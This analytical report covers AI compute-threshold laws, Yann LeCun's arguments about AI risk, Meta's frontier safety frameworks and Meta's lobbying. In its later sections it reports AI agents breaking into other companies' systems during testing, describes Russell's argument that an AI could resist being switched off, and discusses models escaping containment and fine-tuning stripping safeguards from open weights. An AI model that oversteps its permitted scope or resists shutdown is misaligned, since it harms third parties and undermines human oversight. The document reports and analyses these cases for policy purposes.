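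Pistillo and Villalobos treat these as loopholes to close, and other defenders of thresholds concede that compute is a crude measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it should be used as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and not as the sole basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take. Compute suits this role because a developer can calculate it before training begins, an outsider can check it against records of hardware use, and a start-up or university knows immediately that it is exempt. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but someone first has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test. Wiener's office made a similar case for SB 1047, saying that a model above the line would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today".

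A compute threshold works best on the first model to reach a new level of ability, because large developers tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones. It works less well on the models that follow, and the strongest open-weight models have mostly followed closed ones. For example, Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open-weight model, was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold can therefore miss an open release that nobody can withdraw, while covering a closed model that its developer could switch off the same day.

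Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models. a16z, the venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, wanted them to focus on malicious uses instead of regulating models. That would avoid the counting problem but mean waiting until someone misuses a model.

### How California and New York use compute now

A year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He could accept the threshold this time because it triggered much lighter requirements. SB 53 makes developers disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, but does not require them to meet a standard of care before release. All developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release one, and the largest must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a serious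 incident to the state.

SB 53 closes some of the gaps that critics found in SB 1047. It counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training, and it considers the company's annual revenue as well as the model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that the revenue test would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. According to the committee, legislators later raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a plan for independent audits.

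New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a $100 million cost test. It also covered any model distilled from a covered one if the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she and the legislature agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely and adopt its $500 million revenue test. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

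Meta's revenue is far above the threshold in both states. But SB 53 requires a report at release only for models above its compute threshold, so California may not have required one for Muse Spark Open. LeCun's prediction about liability remains untested because neither state holds a developer liable for what others do with its weights.

### Why LeCun dismisses the doom arguments

LeCun's confidence about regulation rests on a technical judgement. He told the Senate in 2023 that language models could not plan or reason, only retrieve plans from their training data and adapt them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he also thinks they lack persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. He thinks machines will need a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of their actions. He often points out that a child can learn to load a dishwasher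 with little practice, which no robot can do.

In talks from 2023 onward he added a simple calculation. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the chance that a 1,000-token answer is entirely correct is about 37%, and at 10,000 tokens it is close to zero. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that models never recover from errors is wrong. Current models reread their work, run their code and correct what fails, and they routinely complete tasks that take far more than 10,000 tokens.

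LeCun has a separate argument about motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans want to dominate because they evolved in competitive social groups. They argued that intelligence alone does not produce this desire and that nobody needs to build it into a machine. Russell replied that year that even without this desire, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that designers would correct the goal if it caused trouble. He proposes what he calls objective-driven AI, a system that plans its actions to satisfy built-in guardrails.

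He expects this safety to come gradually, as it did in aviation. In May 2024 he compared worrying about superintelligence to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for transatlantic jets, before anyone had invented the jet engine. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun was still using the comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, and that an all-powerful AI cannot appear suddenly because progress comes step by step in many fields.

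Aviation is an awkward analogy for LeCun, who opposes rules on the underlying technology. Regulators certify jet engines separately from the aircraft that carry them, before any passenger boards. They can also ground a whole fleet after a crash, which has given engineers time to learn from failures. Meta cannot withdraw an open-weight model in this way once people have downloaded it.

### The forecasts and the motives in 2026

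LeCun has changed his view of what language models can do, though not his conclusion. Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*, contains a transcript of LeCun's June 2026 speech at the United Nations. LeCun called language models smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He said they can "invent new things a little bit" in those areas. This was a large concession, since three years earlier he had said they could not reason. But it was still too small, because later in 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

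LeCun has a better record on the physical world. Domestic robots still cannot do a child's chores, and he is probably right that text alone is a poor way to learn them. His forecast at the UN that human-level intelligence would not arrive within two or three years remains open.

LeCun's two exceptions, code and mathematics, matter a great deal for safety, though. Breaking into computers largely involves code, so an AI can be dangerous there without understanding the physical world. AI research also consists largely of code and mathematics. LeCun says that AI systems can improve themselves only in these two areas, but they may be the areas that matter most. He could reply that AI systems that are better at programming won't discover the new kind of AI he thinks is necessary. He may be right, but that is a guess about where future ideas will come from, and it is little reason to have no concerns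 at all.

LeCun nonetheless said he had "zero concerns" about the recent run of intrusions by AI agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told her. He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

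This is a plausible account of the agents' motives. Agents told to hack in a test could go on hacking without any wish for power, which counts against the popular picture of a machine that wants to rule. But it does not rebut Russell's argument, because his robot is also trying to do what it was told. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and they did so without any desire to dominate.

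His remedy is also harder to apply to the models he wants released. If safety depends on a well-built sandbox, everyone who downloads a capable model has to build one. LeCun says many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Most people who run open-weight models know less about it than the labs do.

### LeCun after Meta

In June 2026 LeCun told an audience at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris why he had left Meta six months earlier. Zuckerberg had supported his work on world models, he said, but a reorganisation in 2025 redirected his old laboratory towards the Llama group's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he still describes himself as on good terms with Zuckerberg. He also recalled weekly arguments among Meta's leaders over Llama 2, in which he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer,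 pushed for release until Zuckerberg agreed.

LeCun has become blunter about regulation since he left Meta. At VivaTech he attacked the US order that restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, comparing it to a ban on the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). Those were closed models from a company he often criticises, so his objection was to limits on access in general. At the UN he called such limits "medieval obscurantism" and said people had widely overstated the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons. He did not repeat his 2023 remark that some models should stay closed.

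On 22 November 2026, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, at first withheld the language model in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recounts a Cornell test in which readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size that was already public. The fear looks excessive in hindsight, but one false alarm about a weak model is little evidence about models that can break into companies. Anthropic denies seeking a ban, and the mandatory tests it wants would block an open model only if the model failed.

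LeCun and Zuckerberg still agree that a few companies should not control AI, but they worry about different dangers. LeCun expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and thinks that a handful of American and Chinese systems would reduce the diversity of the world's languages, cultures and politics. His answer is Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions in many countries to train a shared open model without handing over their data. Each would train on its own computers and exchange only the model's parameters. He says he tried to persuade Meta to lead something like it, but the idea "didn't quite fly".

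Zuckerberg and LeCun are far apart on superintelligence. Zuckerberg is building toward it with language models, and its risks are one of his reasons for being careful about what Meta releases. LeCun said at VivaTech that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through such models, and called people who believe otherwise "LLM pilled". He has a commercial stake in being right, because his new company, AMI Labs, is a bet on a different kind of AI. Zuckerberg has an even larger stake in the opposite view. If Zuckerberg is right about how close superintelligence is, he cannot rely on LeCun's main reason for being relaxed about releasing the weights.

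## Meta's safety frameworks and its lobbying against binding rules

Meta has its own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It published them in February 2025 as the Frontier AI Framework and rewrote them in April 2026. Over the same period it lobbied against several laws that would have put binding duties on developers.

### The 2025 framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the follow-up summit in Paris. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which announced the framework, also called open release "not optional" if America was to keep its lead.

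The procedure that Meta (2025) set out in version 1.1 has four steps:

1. Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. There were six, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each had to be plausible, devastating, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy.
2. For each outcome, experts write threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to bring it about. In one, a small group with little training learns to carry out complex chemical or biological work.
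3. Meta tests an early version of the model for the abilities each scenario requires. If the model has them, Meta tests further, sometimes with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.
4. Senior staff assign the model a risk level and decide what to do with it.

The framework set three risk levels. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model, would not release a high-risk one, and could release a moderate-risk one. A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to complete it. A model was critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

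By Meta's definition, a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet the definition, because an attacker could use the other one. A critical rating could also be temporary. Meta would pause work and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model's rating could drop to high.

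Meta set no numerical thresholds. It said the science of evaluation was not robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so senior decision-makers would judge what counted as significant. Meta described the science of early 2025 fairly, but relying on internal judgment left outsiders with no way to check whether the company had followed its own rules.

### How the choice of baseline shrinks uplift

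An uplift study needs a comparison group, and Meta defined its group as people with existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Including existing AI models can greatly reduce the measured uplift. To take invented figures, suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmful task with the web alone, 40% can do it with AI models that are already public, and 42% can do it with Meta's new model. The new model's uplift is 32 percentage points compared with the web alone, but only 2 points under Meta's definition.

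Uplift over existing AI models: 42 − 40 = 2 percentage points

Uplift over no AI: 42 − 10 = 32 percentage points

Under Meta's definition the uplift is 2 points, which few people would call significant. Once Meta releases the model, the baseline for the next one rises to 42%. If each new model adds 2 points, 16 releases raise the success rate from 10% to 42%, but no single release shows an uplift of more than 2 points. Meta's next model looks safer because the baseline includes Meta's earlier releases.

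There is a good argument for measuring uplift this way, because if 40% of novices can already do the task, withholding the new model prevents very little harm and denies everyone else the benefits. But this assumes that the existing models will stay available to attackers. If the 40% comes from a closed model, its developer can improve the safeguards or ban suspicious users, and fewer novices may then succeed. Releasing an open-weight model of the same ability makes the 40% permanent. Meta's definition does not distinguish between open and closed models in the baseline, although the difference matters more for Meta than for most of its rivals.

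### What changed in April 2026

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D in its safety index, in which no company scored above C+. Meta replaced its safety framework nine months later, a day before it launched Muse Spark. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the three levels but redefines them.

| Level | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
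| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop only with sufficient safeguards |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with sufficient safeguards |
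| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario: deploy |

A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, a much lower bar than being indispensable. Meta now also assigns the risk level before it adds safeguards, so a company that overestimates its safeguards should still notice that the underlying model is dangerous. These changes make the framework stricter about when a model is flagged.

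Version 2 changes Meta's response to high-risk and critical-risk models less than its wording suggests. It replaces "stop" with "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". Version 1.1 already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate, and version 2 still bars Meta from continuing with a critical-risk model until safeguards reduce the risk. But much more now depends on whether Meta judges its safeguards correctly.

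Meta partly fixed the baseline in version 2. Under version 1.1, an outcome was in scope only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools, so Meta could have dropped an attack from its list once AI models had made it possible. Meta now asks whether people could achieve the outcome without general-purpose AI. Its cybersecurity scenarios also compare an attack's cost with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". But Meta kept the old definition of an uplift study, with existing AI models in the comparison group. In the invented example, the attack would stay on Meta's list, but an uplift study could still give a result of 2 points.

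Meta also relies less on uplift studies than before, because version 2 contains some fixed tests. In cybersecurity, it gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and moves on to realistic attacks on whole networks. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a chance *p* of success on each attempt would reach that mark when

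1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ ≥ 0.75, or *p* ≥ 13%

A model that is fairly unreliable at hacking still triggers the harder tests. This is sensible, because an attacker can also try ten times. The threshold does not change when rivals release better models.

The sample standard for biological safeguards is less demanding. It uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. To pass this part of the assessment, a model would have to respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may demand more of stronger models.

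Version 2 adds loss of control to the catastrophic risks. Meta concentrates on two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta examines a model more closely if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose such risks.

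Meta also adopted a compute threshold. It now treats a model as frontier AI if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models. The threshold and the kinds of training it counts match those in California's SB 53, which had taken effect three months earlier. The law probably influenced the new framework, which also has the whistleblower channel and the reports on internal use that California requires.

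### Safeguards that users can remove

For an open-weight model, most of this depends on whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Under version 2 of its framework, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain an openly released model, so before release it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to find the upper limit of what they could achieve. A model that moves from closed to open release also needs an updated safety report.

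But several of the safeguards in version 2 work only on Meta's servers, including filters on inputs and outputs, limits on request rates, identity checks and monitoring for abuse. The model's safety training stays with the released weights, but fine-tuning removed it from Llama 2. On a strict reading, version 2 should stop Meta from releasing the weights of any model that it rates high-risk before safeguards, unless it has found safeguards that fine-tuning can't cheaply undo. Meta doesn't state this consequence anywhere in the framework. One candidate for such a safeguard is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which Meta says it does. An attacker would then have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model.

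Muse Spark Open is therefore an important test, because the original Muse Spark had a likely high-risk rating in chemistry and biology. Meta says it evaluated the open model under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the policy's third name in under two years, and found that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement gives no figure for how well the safeguards hold up after fine-tuning. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

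Publishing the full report after release is more serious for an open-weight model than for a closed one, which Meta could still correct or withdraw. Meta counts outside scrutiny as a benefit of open release, but when outside researchers find a dangerous ability in a released model, attackers already have access to it too.

Passing the tests does not guarantee that Meta will release a model openly. Meta wrote in version 1.1 that it intended "to continue to openly release models", but it dropped that sentence from the same passage of version 2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, Meta's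 chief AI officer, cited security and performance. If security was a real reason, Meta's safety policy may be limiting what it opens. But keeping its best model closed also suits Meta commercially, so the decision alone is weak evidence of caution.

### Who decides

Under version 1.1, an unnamed leadership team approved releases. In version 2, Meta gives the decision to the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk. This makes it clear who is responsible, but Wang, the chief AI officer, also runs the division that builds the models, so he has a strong interest in launching them. The director is the person best placed to object, but reports to him. In November 2026, Wang called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

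Version 2 gives the board only a general role, overseeing the company's product and regulatory compliance. Zuckerberg went further in his August essay. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) describes his proposal as a safety governance system involving an independent board, and as a response to doubts about how much power Meta would hold. Such a board could ask for evidence and delay a launch. It is a weak check on Zuckerberg himself, though, because he chairs Meta's board and controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

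Outside auditors would be a stronger check. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that soon after the essay, Meta joined other AI companies in a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

### The intrusion during testing

In August 2026, shortly before Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. Chan and Ortutay count at least three such intrusions by the AI industry's models. Aguirre's objection to the essay is based on these cases.

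The case exposes a gap in version 2. Meta lists the loss of "ability to contain AI" among the risks that still need research, not among the outcomes that determine a model's risk level, so a model that escapes its test environment does not automatically receive a high or critical rating. The intrusion could still affect the rating as evidence of hacking ability, depending on how well the other company was defended. Meta has also promised to update a model's safety report promptly after a major incident.

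Most of the framework's decisions concern what Meta may deploy, but this harm occurred in a test. In version 2, Meta acknowledges that loss of control can happen during internal use and promises to assess that risk regularly. It could reasonably answer that tests are meant to find such behaviour, but that defence works only if the model can't reach other people's computers during the tests.

### Lobbying on open weights

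Meta's most successful lobbying has been for open weights. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on whether the government should restrict them, and Meta urged it not to. The department's report that July found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. It also recommended judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. Meta's uplift baseline rests on similar reasoning.

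Meta got most of what it wanted, though many others among the more than 300 respondents also defended open models. Meta made its case again to the Trump administration in March 2025. The AI Action Plan that the White House published that July told agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight AI. By then, competition from Chinese open models had given the government its own reasons to agree.

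In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Sherman argued that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger the open models that start-ups rely on. He also raised objections unrelated to open weights, including that the bill relied on standards that did not exist yet and would fragment regulation between states. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Google, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed it, and he did not give open source as a reason. Meta can claim some credit for the veto, but there is little evidence that its argument about open weights decided it.

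### Lobbying on AI rules generally

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". These objections apply to closed models as much as to open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

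Meta gained little by refusing to sign the code. The Act still applies to it, and the Commission warned that companies that didn't sign would have to show in other ways that they comply and could expect more requests for information. Releasing open weights doesn't help Meta much either, because the Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin points out. Muse Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence, probably qualifies for the exemption, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't at any size, because its licence sets extra terms for companies with higher revenue.

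In the United States, Meta has tried to stop states from writing AI rules. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order gave Meta much less than the ban would have.

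Meta also began spending on state elections. In August 2025 it set up a political committee for California, and the following month it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for races in other states. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. Meta said it was responding to the growing number of inconsistent state rules. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on that year's state races, starting in Texas and Illinois, where it backed Republicans through one new group and Democrats through another. That sum is about three hours of Meta's revenue, but it is large for state legislative races, which often cost less than $1 million.

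Meta's election spending is lobbying on AI rules generally, since Meta did not limit it to candidates with a position on open weights. Its effect on legislation is hard to measure, because super PACs support candidates rather than bills, and a legislator may avoid proposing a law that Meta would oppose. Meta also reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. It is hard to tell how much of that went to AI, because companies have to disclose only the total and a list of subjects, and Meta also lobbies on privacy and child safety.

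Meta has not opposed every binding rule. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a Meta spokesperson called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation. Meta had already promised in Seoul to do much of what the law requires. But the law makes those promises enforceable, so Meta now risks a fine in California if it ignores its own framework. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing a similar requirement, Meta's framework would become voluntary again.
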